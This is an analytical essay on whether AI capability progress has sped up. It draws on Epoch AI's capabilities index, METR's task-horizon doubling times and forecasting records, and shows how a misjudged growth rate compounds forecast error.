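AI progress seems to have changed pace at least once. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Similarly, METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that its task horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the recent pace may be a little slower than METR estimated.

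The change in Epoch's index isn't a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, which requires progress to jump ten years ahead of the old trend in a single step. At the new pace, AI gets about 0.9 years further ahead of that trend each year, so it would take about 11 years to get ten years ahead. But the change was fairly sharp and has lasted more than two years, which is closer to what scenario planners mean by a break in trend.

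A change in growth rate that looks small can make a forecast badly wrong. A forecaster who assumed that METR's horizon would keep doubling every 196 days would expect it to grow 3.6-fold in a year. If it doubled every 89 days instead, it would grow 17-fold, and her forecast would be almost 5 times too low after one year and 22 times too low after two. Like the economist whose model kept returning to an old average, she would keep erring in the same direction until she updated the rate.

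It is harder to say who foresaw the change. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament clearly expected slower progress than occurred. Kokotajlo's 2021 story was more accurate about what AI would be able to do, but the person who graded it checked individual claims, not the pace of progress. Yudkowsky's higher probability for the Olympiad is some evidence of foresight, but at 16% he still thought it unlikely.

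Epoch's newer figures, which run to September 2026, show the index rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is roughly the same rate as before, so they don't show a continuing acceleration. This fits the finding that feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, but it can't prove it, because companies have kept adding inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If spending on chips slowed while the index kept rising by 14 points a year, that would be better evidence of strong feedback than another record score.
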